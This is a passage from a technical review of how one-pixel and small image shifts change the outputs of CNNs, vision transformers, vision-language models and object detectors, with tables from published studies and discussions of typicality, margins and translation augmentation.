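The networks in these tests are old, but Shifman and Weiss repeated the crop test with newer ones in 2024. They tested a small (T) and a large (L) version of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, both trained only on ImageNet. They also tested two vision transformers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. OpenCLIP learned to match pictures to captions from two billion pairs, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across the tokens through many layers.

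They moved the usual central test crop by one pixel. They used 1,000 test photographs in which the object lies inside every possible window, so no shift could push it out of view. They compared the predicted class before and after the shift, and did the same for the best match in their retrieval test among 1,300 pictures of the same class. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each stayed the same.

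| Network | Accuracy | Class, random shift | Class, worst shift | Match, random shift | Match, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

A random one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's label in 2.4% of cases. If an adversary chooses the direction of the shift, the label changes for 6.5% of photographs and the best match changes for 37.6%. If the adversary can shift the image by up to nine pixels, these figures rise to 15.8% and 73.1%.

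The 5.5% flip rate that Shifman and Weiss measured for ResNet-50 is near the bottom of the range that Azulay and Weiss found with crops. Shifman and Weiss used easier conditions, with the object always in full view and no resizing after the crop, so the two results agree reasonably well.

### Does the retrieval test exaggerate?

Even a tiny change in the features can change which picture is the best match, which may explain why 37.6% is so much higher than 6.5%. Suppose the best match for a photograph has a similarity of 0.912 and the runner-up has 0.911. If the shift lowers the first by 0.002 and doesn't change the second, the runner-up becomes the best match. Such near-ties must be common with 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object to choose from.

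In one example, Shifman and Weiss ran DINOv2 on 1,024 crops of a photograph of a baby holding a lens cap, and the best match alternated between only four training pictures. These resemble the photograph, so the features remained meaningful. How often the match changes also depends on the dataset. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, DINOv2's match stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift for 74.9% of images, compared with 62.4% on ImageNet, although DINOv2 classified Places365 images much less accurately.

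The test is still useful. Shifman and Weiss chose it because many systems use the features of a network like DINOv2 directly, for search or as input to another model, and don't use its ImageNet label. In image search, a changed top result is a real change in output. A network can also do well on the test. The alias-free CNN of Michaeli and colleagues kept the same match under the worst one-pixel shift for 89.8% of the photographs. But the 37.6% is an unreliable measure of how far the features moved, because it also depends on how close together the candidates' features are.

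### Whether scale removes the problem

Shifman and Weiss's measurements give only limited support to some researchers' expectation that larger training sets will eliminate the problem. They quote a 2022 paper by Gunasekar, which suggested that robustness might come from the size of the dataset rather than the design of the model.

Larger models of the same design change their labels less often when an image shifts. Going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L, with the same training set, nearly halves the rate at which random shifts change the label, from 3.9% to 2.1%. Michaeli and Soudry found the same pattern with circular shifts. A larger version of their small unmodified transformer had a consistency of 91.4%, up from 83.7%. It was also much more accurate, at 82.0%, but its accuracy fell 11 points, to 70.9%, under the worst allowed shift for each image.

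More training data seems to help less. DINOv2 was trained on far more images than ConvNeXt-L but scores slightly lower in every shift column of the table. With only 1,000 test photographs, these differences are too small to rank the two models, but they rule out a large benefit from the extra images. OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, keeps its predicted class about as often as ResNet-50. That comparison is less fair, because Shifman and Weiss determined OpenCLIP's class from its nearest neighbours instead of training a classifier on top.

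A better classifier can become more consistent without becoming less sensitive, because the same disturbance flips fewer labels when the top class leads by a wider margin. Shifman and Weiss noticed that worst-case class robustness tends to follow accuracy, and it fell for DINOv2 on ImageNet-A, a set of especially hard photographs. With a larger ConvNeXt model, the best match improved proportionally less than the label did. Failures under the worst shift fell from 40.8 to 34.4% for the best match and from 10.2 to 5.7% for the label.

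Vision transformers also have a stride. Michaeli and Soudry point out that cutting an image into patches of p × p pixels and projecting each one is the same as a convolution with a stride of p, so a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. Shifman and Weiss saw DINOv2's output oscillate as the image moved and attributed this to the non-overlapping patches. The later layers remove much of the effect, at least for simple patterns. *ResVision* (2026) shifted a pattern of stripes by half a period, which swapped light and dark, and measured the change in the direction of an encoder's representation, from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite direction). For stripes with a period of eight pixels, the change was 1.63 right after the patch projection and 0.047 after the full encoder. Photographs are a harder test than stripes, and the small differences that remain can still change the output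 when two classes have nearly equal scores.

One-pixel flip rates for the encoders that followed DINOv2 are hard to find. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the features of one of its smaller models stay consistent between image sizes of 896 × 512 and 3,584 × 2,048 pixels, but stability under resizing does not guarantee stability under shifts. For DINOv2 itself, *What DINO saw* (2026) used a simple classifier to label each part of a photograph from the model's features. Shifting the image circularly changed the average overlap between the predicted and true regions only from 0.762 to 0.760. However, an average like this can stay flat while individual predictions change, if the shift corrects about as many errors as it causes.

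### Questions about shifted pictures

Encoders like these supply the visual input to vision-language models, which generate text in response to a picture and a question. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. Its answer changed from yes to no after a circular shift of two pixels to the left.

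The systematic test used pictures shifted left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, again circularly, giving eight shifted copies of each. The questions came from NaturalBench, which pairs every question with two pictures that require different answers, so a model cannot succeed by ignoring the picture. The two closed models answered questions about only the first 560 images.

| Model | Shifted copies with a changed answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
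|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |

These shifts are larger than one pixel in the original picture, but resizing the picture for the model can shrink them. LLaVA-1.5 reduces every picture to 336 × 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes 1.3 pixels. This may be one reason the oldest design in the list looks the most stable.

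A changed answer is not always an error, because a circular shift of 16 pixels can cut an object at the edge and move the piece to the opposite side, where a careful observer might count it as a second object. On SeedBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions, shifts changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at least once for 31% of the images with counting questions and 14% of the images with questions about the whole scene. Wrapped edges might explain part of this gap, but they cannot explain why answers about the whole scene change at all. Hosted models such as GPT-4o also sometimes give different answers to identical requests, which would raise their measured rates of change.

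Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, removed that last source of noise by computing the model's probability for each answer option and taking the most probable one. They used the newer Qwen3-VL-2B and SeedBench, and again made eight circular shifts per image, of up to 16 pixels. The answer changed for 6.2% of the shifted copies, and 16.8% of the images had at least one change. According to *RADIO1D* (2026), Qwen3-VL uses the SigLIP 2 encoder, a widely used recent design, so these figures measure SigLIP 2 indirectly, through a language model's answers.

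Accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points in that test, because the shift turned a right answer into a wrong one for 694 of the 27,944 shifted copies and a wrong answer into a right one for 618. Nearly all of the instability would therefore go undetected if only accuracy were measured.

Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with scale. They tested eight models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3 families, and in each family the larger models were no more stable than the smallest. For example, the share of images with at least one changed answer rose from 47% for Gemma-3-4B to 67% for Gemma-3-12B. But these shares combine the effects of shifts, rotation, rescaling and misleading text written across the picture, so they don't show how sensitivity to shifts alone changes with size. The text was the most disruptive. In the table above, the larger Qwen2.5-VL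 model is more stable than the smaller one. Some of the small models are also stable without being accurate. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had the fewest changed answers but got only 33% of the questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are well behind the current frontier. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that slight changes in exposure alter the answers of even frontier models. This makes it plausible that frontier models are still sensitive to shifts, but the finding measures only sensitivity to exposure.

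### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, so a shift should move the boxes and change nothing else. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each COCO validation image on a black background at four positions: the original, one pixel across, one pixel down, and both. They scored the detectors with AP50, a measure from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. A box counts as a match if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

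The score is calculated over the whole set of images, so the best and worst positions cannot be found for each image separately. With 5,000 images there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try. Manfredi and Wang therefore went through the images one by one, keeping the position of each that raised the overall score most, and then repeated the search for the position that lowered it most.

| Detector | AP50, unshifted | Worst positions | Best positions |
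|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

A one-pixel shift produces a gap of 5.1 to 8.1 points, about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the three detectors. In one photograph, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant at one position and a cow at another. On a sample of 100 images shifted by up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's score ranged from 53.6 to 75.1.

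The unshifted score lies near the middle of each range, so a random shift would change the average little, though it could still change the result for a single image. The gap comes from choosing the best and worst position for each image, and it grows partly because shifts of up to 15 pixels offer 256 positions to choose from instead of four.

CenterNet was the least robust, although it was the only one of the three trained with random crops. Manfredi and Wang take this as confirmation that augmentation is not enough. But CenterNet also has a different backbone and a simpler way of discarding duplicate boxes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the crops. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) found that the output of CRAFT, then a leading text detector, also varied significantly under shifts of one or two pixels.

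### Do flips occur only near ties?

A changed label is unremarkable if the top two classes were almost equal before the shift. Such near-ties would concentrate the changes in a minority of images, and a rough check of the measurements shows this pattern. In the test of Qwen3-VL-2B, the answer changed for 6.2% of shifted copies. If these changes were spread randomly across images, about 40% of images would have at least one change in eight shifts. Only 16.8% did, and those images averaged about three changes each. DINOv2's label also changed at an average of about three of the eight neighbouring positions in photographs where it changed at all.

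Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence in an answer and the answer's stability under small changes to the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of all questions, and on 88% of those where none of these changes altered its answer.

Near-ties explain only some of these changes. In the butterfly example, the probability of "yes" jumped by large amounts as the picture moved, rather than staying near one half. Shifman and Weiss slid a window across a photograph of a golf ball, and DINOv2's probability for the correct class changed drastically within a few pixels. These are hand-picked cases, and neither study reports how common such jumps are across its test set. On 1,000 photographs, Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence predicted which images were sensitive to shifts, but an image's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training set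 predicted this better.

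## Studies of the training data: which images are sensitive

Azulay and Weiss attribute the differences in sensitivity between images to the training data. Random crops teach a network to give a photograph and its shifted copy the same answer. But the loss, the error that training reduces, is computed only on the training photographs, so a network can bring it close to zero by becoming invariant to shifts of those photographs alone. Azulay and Weiss propose that networks learn only this partial invariance, which extends to a new image only if it looks like the training images.

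### Where photographers put things

This limit would matter little if ImageNet showed objects at every position and size. Azulay and Weiss checked this by hand-marking the eyes in the photographs of one category, Tibetan terriers. The position of the eyes indicates where the dog's face is, and the distance between them indicates how large it appears. Almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. They also ran chi-squared tests for all ImageNet categories and concluded that the dataset is "extremely biased" in the positions and sizes of its objects.

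A chi-squared test compares the number of cases in each bin with the number expected if there were no bias. With over a thousand photographs per category, the test can detect even a slight bias, so a significant result does not show that the bias is strong. The terrier photographs are strongly biased, but terriers are one of 1,000 categories.

Later work confirms that people tend to place the object of interest near the centre, a habit that *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) calls photographer bias. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) mapped object positions in datasets where annotators had outlined the objects, and found most objects in the middle and few near the edges. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) zoomed in on nine locations in the images of six test sets. In all six, classifiers could reach the highest accuracy at the central location. *Corner Cases* (2025) gives every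 ImageNet class a score for centre bias and another for size bias.

Random crops don't remove this bias. With the common recipe, an object moves at most 16 pixels (7% of the window's width) in each direction from its place in the central crop. A centred face stays near the centre, and its size doesn't change.

### Shrinking the picture

If networks learn invariance only for familiar sizes, flips should be more common the further an object's size is from those common in training. In Azulay and Weiss's blank-frame test, the flip rate of the two more modern networks, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, did rise from about 10% for pictures near 220 pixels to about 30% for pictures near 100 pixels. The standard input size is 224 pixels for VGG16 and ResNet50 and 299 pixels for InceptionResNetV2.

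Shrinking a picture changes more than its familiarity. One pixel is 1% of the width of a 100-pixel picture but less than 0.5% of a 220-pixel one. At a total stride of 32, the smaller picture covers about 3 × 3 cells of the last feature map and the larger one about 7 × 7, so global average pooling has fewer cells over which errors can cancel. The networks also classify small pictures less accurately. The higher flip rate is therefore only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

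Training data can influence which images are sensitive to shifts only if the network's architecture allows such sensitivity. Azulay and Weiss trained two small CNNs on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. One had two max-pooling layers with a stride of 2, and the other had a stride of 1 throughout. Both were about 80% accurate. They were then tested on shrunken photographs on a black background, at sizes absent from the training data. A one-pixel shift changed the first network's answer about 10% of the time and never changed the second's, so unfamiliar input alone is not enough to cause flips.

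### Ten nearest neighbours

For a more direct test, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each of 1,000 randomly chosen validation photographs resembled the training set. They passed the central crop of each photograph through ResNet50 and recorded the features after global average pooling, just before the final classifier. They did the same for the entire training set and compared the features by normalized correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same pattern. The typicality of a photograph x is its mean correlation with its ten nearest neighbours x₁, …, x₁₀ in the training set:

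typicality(x) = (1/10) · sum over j from 1 to 10 of corr(φ(x), φ(xⱼ)),

where φ(x) is the list of features. A close-up of a dog's face scores high because the training set contains many pictures like it. A photograph of the same dog at a distance, among several other objects, scores low.

They then used the crop test to shift the photographs by one pixel, so the networks received even the atypical ones in the format used for training. The flip rate was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 0.3 for the least typical, about the same as for small pictures in a blank frame. An average flip rate for crops therefore combines photographs whose label almost never changes with others whose label changes nearly 30% of the time.

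The curves for VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 were similar, although the typicality scores came only from ResNet50. Azulay and Weiss attribute the similarity to the biased dataset that all three networks learned from. But a cluttered photograph is probably hard for any classifier, so the curves would also be similar if difficulty were the cause.

### The same disturbance with different margins

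A photograph of a distant dog among other objects could fit several labels, so a network's scores for the top two classes may be close. Even a small disturbance to the image can then change which class ranks first.

Suppose a network gives a typical photograph a score of 12 for "terrier" and 5 for "spaniel", a margin of 7. It gives an atypical photograph scores of 6.0 and 5.6, a margin of 0.4. In both cases, a one-pixel shift lowers the first score by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.2. The typical photograph now has scores of 11.7 and 5.2 and keeps its label. The atypical one has 5.7 and 5.8, so its label changes, although the network is equally invariant for both photographs.

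Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove the general rule. If any change to an image flips its label, then

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where Δ lists the changes in all class scores and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, ‖Δ‖ is √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36, so a change of this size can flip only images with a margin of 0.51 or less.

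A lower flip rate can result from larger margins or from shifts that change the margin less, and we can't tell which from the flip rate alone. In the next example, also invented, a random shift changes the margin by an amount spread evenly between −M and +M. The label flips when the margin falls below zero.

| Photograph | Learned invariance: margin always 0.4 | Margin only: M always 1 | Flip rate in both cases |
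|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | M = 1 | margin 0.4 | 30% |
| In between | M = 0.5 | margin 0.8 | 10% |
| Typical | M = 0.4 | margin 2 | 0% |

In the second column, the network has learned to react less to shifts of typical photographs, as Azulay and Weiss propose. In the third, it reacts equally to shifts of all photographs but has more room for error on typical ones. Both cases produce the decline from 30% to zero found in the typicality study.

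### Probability and confidence

Azulay and Weiss found that the mean absolute change in the top class's probability also approaches zero for typical photographs. This measure helps to rule out the explanation that atypical photographs change class only because two classes are nearly tied, since the probabilities would then barely change.

It doesn't rule out the margin explanation, because softmax compresses differences between scores when one class is far ahead. With only two classes, the shift in the terrier example lowers the top class's probability from 0.9991 to 0.9985 for the typical photograph and from 0.60 to 0.48 for the atypical one. The second drop is about 200 times larger, although the scores changed by the same amounts. Comparing how much the shift disturbs the network's response to each photograph requires the scores before softmax.

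Azulay and Weiss expected typicality to be related to confidence, the probability of the top class, since a network should assign higher confidence to an image when it has trained on many similar ones. Typicality still seemed to predict sensitivity better than confidence did, which is the paper's best evidence against a pure margin explanation. If only the margin mattered, confidence ought to be the better predictor of flips, because it is computed from the network's own scores.

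However, confidence is an imperfect measure of the margin. If the top class has a probability of 0.50, the runner-up might have 0.49 or 0.01, and the margin between their scores would be 0.02 or 3.9 respectively. Azulay and Weiss compared two separate plots and did not check whether typicality still predicts flips among images with equal margins. Typicality could therefore predict flips better than confidence partly because it reflects the margin more accurately.

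Kalita and Singh did measure the changes in the scores, but for other disturbances: a rotation by two degrees, slight changes in brightness and contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. They tested ImageNet-trained networks with a new final layer on three sets of natural photographs and one of retinal scans. For the CNNs, the size of the change was almost unrelated to the margin (rank correlation −0.02). Most of the images that flipped had small margins.

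This result favours the margin explanation. If typical images had both larger margins and smaller disturbances, the correlation should have been clearly negative. But the tests included no shifts and did not measure typicality. Two opposite effects may also have cancelled out. An image that strongly activates a network's features gets large scores, so the same percentage change moves them further.

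### Other accounts of the pattern

Independent replications of the typicality study are hard to find, but other research suggests further causes. One is the amount of sharp detail in an image, which has nothing to do with the training set. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016) derives a prediction of sensitivity from the way small shifts change pixels. In a smooth area, where neighbouring pixels might have the values 0.50 and 0.52, a one-pixel shift changes a value by 0.02. At a sharp edge between 0.1 and 0.9, it changes a value by 0.8. The effect on the output also depends on how strongly the network responds to each pixel. For random shifts with variance σ² in each direction, the predicted variance of the output is

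V = σ² · ‖GF‖²,

where GF is the product of the image's gradients and the network's gradients. In tests with AlexNet, the predictions correlated highly with the measured sensitivity as long as the disturbances were small.

The formula is a linear approximation, and a one-pixel shift is a large step at a sharp edge. But a photograph with many small objects probably contains more edges than a close-up of one face. Such photographs would then be sensitive because of their detail, and atypical for the separate reason that photographers seldom take them. Testing this would require comparing typical and atypical photographs with equally strong edges.

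Sensitivity could also lower the typicality score. ResNet50's features depend on how an image lines up with the network's sampling grid, and two similar photographs rarely line up the same way. If an image's features change a lot with alignment, they will tend to correlate less with its neighbours' features, even when the images show the same thing. Azulay and Weiss cite evidence that this similarity hardly depends on which network is used, but most such networks also downsample.

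Experiments with large shifts show that networks can apply invariance learned on one set of images to another. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) trained VGG16 on small items placed anywhere on a black canvas, then trained it further on items from another dataset, always at one location. For most pairs of datasets, the network could then recognise the new items at locations where it had never seen them. A later version of the work, *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021), notes that the network may have learned more invariance than the exceptions suggest, because further training can erase earlier learning.

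This result conflicts with a strict reading of the hypothesis, in which invariance never extends to images that look different. The result is weaker evidence about one-pixel flips, because the researchers measured accuracy across the canvas, and a network can recognise an item at nearly every location but still change its answer at scattered positions in between.

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports that networks learn their invariances mainly from variation in the data, whichever augmentation they train with. Translation is the exception, because standard augmentation strengthens invariance to it. This fits photographers' bias, the tendency to centre objects, which leaves little variation in position for networks to learn from.

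The typicality study identifies which photographs are likely to be sensitive to shifts, but it reports a correlation across existing photographs and networks, which cannot establish the cause. An experiment that changed the training set and kept the same test photographs would rule out edges and clutter as explanations. Training on similar images would probably both widen the margins and reduce the disturbance, so the experiment would also have to record the scores before softmax to separate the two effects.

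## Training experiments: what translation augmentation teaches a network

To isolate the effect of augmentation, researchers train the same network twice, once on shifted copies of the training images and once on the unshifted originals. Zhang did this with two networks on CIFAR-10, and Chaman and Dokmanić did it with two others. Augmentation removed between 56% and 79% of the label changes that random shifts caused on test images, depending on the network. Some label changes remained partly because of what a classifier's training loss measures.

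### What the loss measures

Let xᵢ be a training image, yᵢ its correct label, and p(y | x) the probability that the network gives to class y for image x. Training with translation augmentation minimises

L = average over i and Δ of −log p(yᵢ | T(xᵢ, Δ)),

where T(xᵢ, Δ) is again the image shifted by Δ. Each term compares the output for one copy with the correct label. No term compares the outputs for two copies with each other. If the network gives the correct label a probability near 1 for every copy, the copies also agree, but only because they share a label.

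In a hypothetical example, a training photograph of an otter has two shifted copies. One network gives "otter" a probability of 0.95 for the first copy and 0.60 for the second, while another gives 0.755 for both. The mean loss is 0.28 for each network, although only the first network's output changes with the shift.

The formula has no term for a photograph outside the training set, so Azulay and Weiss expect only partial invariance. Whether training produces partial or full invariance depends on the architecture, the data and how the optimiser changes the weights.

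Azulay and Weiss note that guaranteeing full invariance for every input pattern could even hurt performance on datasets with a strong photographer's bias. If dogs' faces, for example, nearly always appear in the middle of the picture at one size, their position and size are useful clues, and a network that can use them may reach a lower loss than one that can't.

The argument shows only what the loss permits. Networks often generalise far beyond what their loss requires, so experiments are needed to measure how far learned invariance extends.

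### How many positions a network sees

The common ImageNet recipe has 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible crop positions for each photograph. A training run of 90 passes, a common length, covers at most 90 of them, or 8%. The expected number is about 86, because some positions repeat.

Pairs of neighbouring crops are even rarer. There are 33 × 32 = 1,056 pairs of crop positions one pixel apart horizontally, but for any one photograph, the network is trained on both crops from only about seven of these pairs on average. Training therefore provides little direct evidence that a one-pixel shift leaves the label unchanged.

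Even a network that has seen its training images in nearly every position can change its answer when a new image is shifted, so gaps in coverage are not the whole explanation. Chaman and Dokmanić trained a ResNet-18 for 250 passes through CIFAR-10 with random circular shifts, then tested it with shifts of up to three pixels. If the training shifts had the same range in each direction, there were 49 possible positions, and each training image appeared in each position about five times on average. The network still changed its answer for 2.2% of the shifted test images.

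### Augmentation compared with blur

Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without shifted copies of the training images, and with and without a blur before each downsampling step. The strongest blur takes a weighted average over seven neighbouring values along each axis. The table gives percentages, and consistency is how often the network assigns the same class to two randomly shifted copies of the same test image.

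| Shifted copies in training | Blur | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, random shift | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 91.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Yes | None | 93.4 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| No | Strongest | 93.0 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| Yes | Strongest | 93.2 | 93.2 | 98.8 |

Augmentation reduces the share of disagreeing pairs from 11.9% to 3.4%. Blur reduces it to 1.9% in a network trained without shifted copies, so changing the architecture helped more here than training on the same shifts used in the test. The two methods also complement each other, since adding blur to the augmented network removes about two thirds of its remaining disagreements.

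On randomly shifted images, the augmented network without blur is the most accurate of the four, at 93.8%, but it is less consistent than either blurred network, so its errors depend more on the image's position.

The second network, a DenseNet, already averages neighbouring values when it downsamples. Augmentation raised the consistency of the ordinary version from 94.8% to 97.7%. With the strongest blur, augmentation raised consistency only from 98.8% to 98.9%. All of these tests used circular shifts and circular padding, which exclude border effects.

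Chaman and Dokmanić found a similar gain from augmentation in two larger networks, again with circular shifts. They compared augmentation with adaptive sampling, which chooses the downsampling grid according to the content of the feature map. The version of adaptive sampling in the table also includes a mild blur.

| Network and training | Accuracy, unshifted | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no shifted copies | 91.96 | 90.88 |
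| ResNet-18, shifted copies | 94.33 | 97.84 |
| ResNet-18, adaptive sampling, no shifted copies | 94.53 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, no shifted copies | 90.05 | 88.96 |
| ResNet-50, shifted copies | 94.77 | 97.64 |
| ResNet-50, adaptive sampling, no shifted copies | 93.80 | 100 |

When Chaman and Dokmanić also trained the networks with adaptive sampling on shifted copies, accuracy was 94.61% for ResNet-18 and 94.39% for ResNet-50. They consider this comparable, within training noise, to the 94.33% and 94.77% of the ordinary networks trained on shifted copies. But the consistency column shows that augmentation had not taught the ordinary networks everything that adaptive sampling provides, a difference that accuracy alone does not reveal.

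### Images unlike the training set

If augmentation teaches invariance only for familiar images, its benefit should shrink on unfamiliar ones. Azulay and Weiss tested this by training three copies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on images shrunk and placed at random positions on a black background, and one on images enlarged and randomly cropped. Augmentation made one-pixel shifts change a network's answer less often, but mainly for images within the range of sizes and positions that that network's augmentation had produced. They saw no evidence that either augmented network had become invariant to translation in general.

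Both augmentation schemes change an object's size as well as its position. A network trained on shrunken pictures may become unreliable on enlarged ones because it generalises badly across sizes, even if it has learned a good deal about position. The result is still evidence against full invariance, which would hold at every size.

Chaman and Dokmanić kept the size fixed and turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. None of their ResNet-18 networks had trained on upside-down images, and only the network in the first row had trained on shifted copies of the training images.

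| ResNet-18 | Consistency, upright | Consistency, upside down | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted copies in training | 97.84 | 84.94 | 94.22 | 44.97 |
| Blur | 98.19 | 89.21 | 94.28 | 46.21 |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 100 | 93.97 | 44.79 |

The augmented network's prediction changed for 2.2% of the upright images and 15.1% of the inverted ones. Chaman and Dokmanić take this to confirm that the gains from augmentation do not carry over to unfamiliar patterns.

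Smaller margins could also account for much of the increase in the augmented network's rate of changed answers. All three networks misclassified more than half of the inverted images, so their margins on these images were probably small. The blurred network's results support this explanation, because its rate of changed answers rose from 1.8% to 10.8% even though it was not trained on shifted copies.

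The comparison also lacks a network with neither augmentation nor blur. That network changed its answer 9.1% of the time on upright images, but its rate on inverted images is needed to tell how much of the learned invariance transfers. A rate of 40% would mean that augmentation still prevents most changes on inverted images, while 16% would mean that almost none of its benefit remains. The test does show that an augmented network is not invariant on unfamiliar images.

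In a related test, Chaman and Dokmanić erased square patches at random places in upright test images. Larger patches made the augmented and the blurred networks less consistent, while networks with adaptive sampling stayed 100% consistent. Erasing a patch makes an image less like the training images, but it also hides part of the object and adds four sharp edges. Any of these changes could make a network more sensitive to shifts.

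### Small training shifts, large test shifts

In other experiments, augmentation looks far more effective. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) placed each 32 × 32 CIFAR image in the middle of a 48 × 48 frame filled with the dataset's average colour. Gunasekar then enlarged the frame to 224 × 224 pixels and trained several kinds of network for 1,600 passes through the training data. In testing, the image could be shifted within the 48 × 48 frame by up to eight pixels in each direction, which gives 17 × 17 = 289 positions without cutting off any of the image.

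Without augmentation, a standard ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.9% of CIFAR-10 images when they were centred, but only 81.8% when they were at the worst position. Part of this loss came from batch normalization, which rescales feature maps using statistics collected during training. A version with a different normalization method correctly classified 91.5% of images at the best position and 88.0% at the worst.

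Gunasekar then added random mirroring and shifts of up to four pixels to the training of the second version. Accuracy rose to 96.0% at the best position and 95.6% at the worst, although the training shifts covered only 81 of the 289 positions. Training with one-pixel shifts was enough to make the convolutional networks' accuracy nearly constant across the whole range. Gunasekar calls this "meta generalization", because small shifts in training protect against much larger ones in testing.

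The same held for TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, where convolutional networks trained with four-pixel shifts remained accurate up to 16 pixels from the centre in each direction. CaiT, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor attention, needed more augmentation. Without any, their accuracy on shifted CIFAR images fell by as much as 30 to 50%. They became much more robust when heavy distortions, erased patches and blended images were added to the four-pixel shifts. On TinyImageNet, CaiT then remained accurate for shifts of up to 20 pixels, horizontal and vertical movement added together, and ResMLP for shifts of up to 14.

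The stride may explain why convolutional networks extrapolate so well in this experiment. Gunasekar changed the first stride of ResNet-18 from 2 to 1, which halves the network's total stride from 32 pixels to 16. The enlargement turns one CIFAR pixel into about 4.7 input pixels, so the sampling grid repeats every 16/4.7 ≈ 3.4 CIFAR pixels. Training shifts of up to four pixels therefore cover every alignment of the image with the grid. Apart from effects at the borders, a shift of eight pixels produces only alignments that occurred in training.

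One-pixel training shifts also sample this cycle fairly evenly. Along each axis, an image can move by −4.7, 0 or +4.7 input pixels, which correspond to points 11.3, 0 and 4.7 of the 16-pixel cycle. CaiT and ResMLP have learned parameters that vary with image position, so their responses do not repeat in this way. This may explain why they need more augmentation, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

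### Learned invariance for new objects

Gunasekar's networks were trained and tested on the same classes. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers showed networks small items on a black canvas and tested them with objects from other datasets. They measured accuracy and also compared the networks' features for new items at different positions, making this comparison before further training could change what the networks had learned.

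Their measure is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U),

where T is the average similarity between the features of one item at two positions, and U is the average similarity between the features of two different items. A value of 1 means that moving an item leaves its features unchanged. A value of 0 means that a moved item looks as different to the network as another item does. Subtracting U prevents a network that gives every image the same features from getting a high score.

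In untrained networks, the invariance measure I was below 0.2 in almost all cases. After training at all positions, it was close to 1 for items from the training dataset and averaged 0.83 for items from datasets not used in training. Those datasets included handwritten digits, Japanese characters, clothing and rendered 3D objects, so the invariance extended well beyond images that closely resembled the training images.

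Further training can undo learned translation invariance. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on the 3D objects at all positions on the canvas until accuracy reached at least 95%, then continued training on the same kind of objects at only one position on the left. Accuracy across the whole canvas fell to 79.6%, apparently because the networks learned to ignore areas where objects no longer appeared.

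To test what the training data must contain, Biscione and Bowers trained VGG16 on letters placed on a canvas divided into nine areas. Each area had its own two letters, so letters appeared all over the canvas, but each one in only one area. After training, the network recognised each letter only in its own area. This is to be expected from the training loss, because a letter's position narrowed the choice to two, and ignoring it would have made the training task harder.

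In the next experiment, the letters A to S appeared on three quarters of the canvas. The network could partly recognise these letters in the remaining quarter if that quarter had stayed empty during training, but it failed to recognise them there if the letters T to Z had filled it. Adding some letters that appeared everywhere did not fully solve the problem for letters confined to one quarter.

Transfer to new objects thus depends on training in which an object's position does not predict its class. Random crops of ImageNet photographs meet this condition only partly, because a crop moves an object only a short way from where the photographer put it. ImageNet training still helps. After learning handwritten letters at one position, a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet recognised 84% of them across the canvas, while a VGG16 without this pretraining recognised 5%, close to chance.

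### Why the studies disagree

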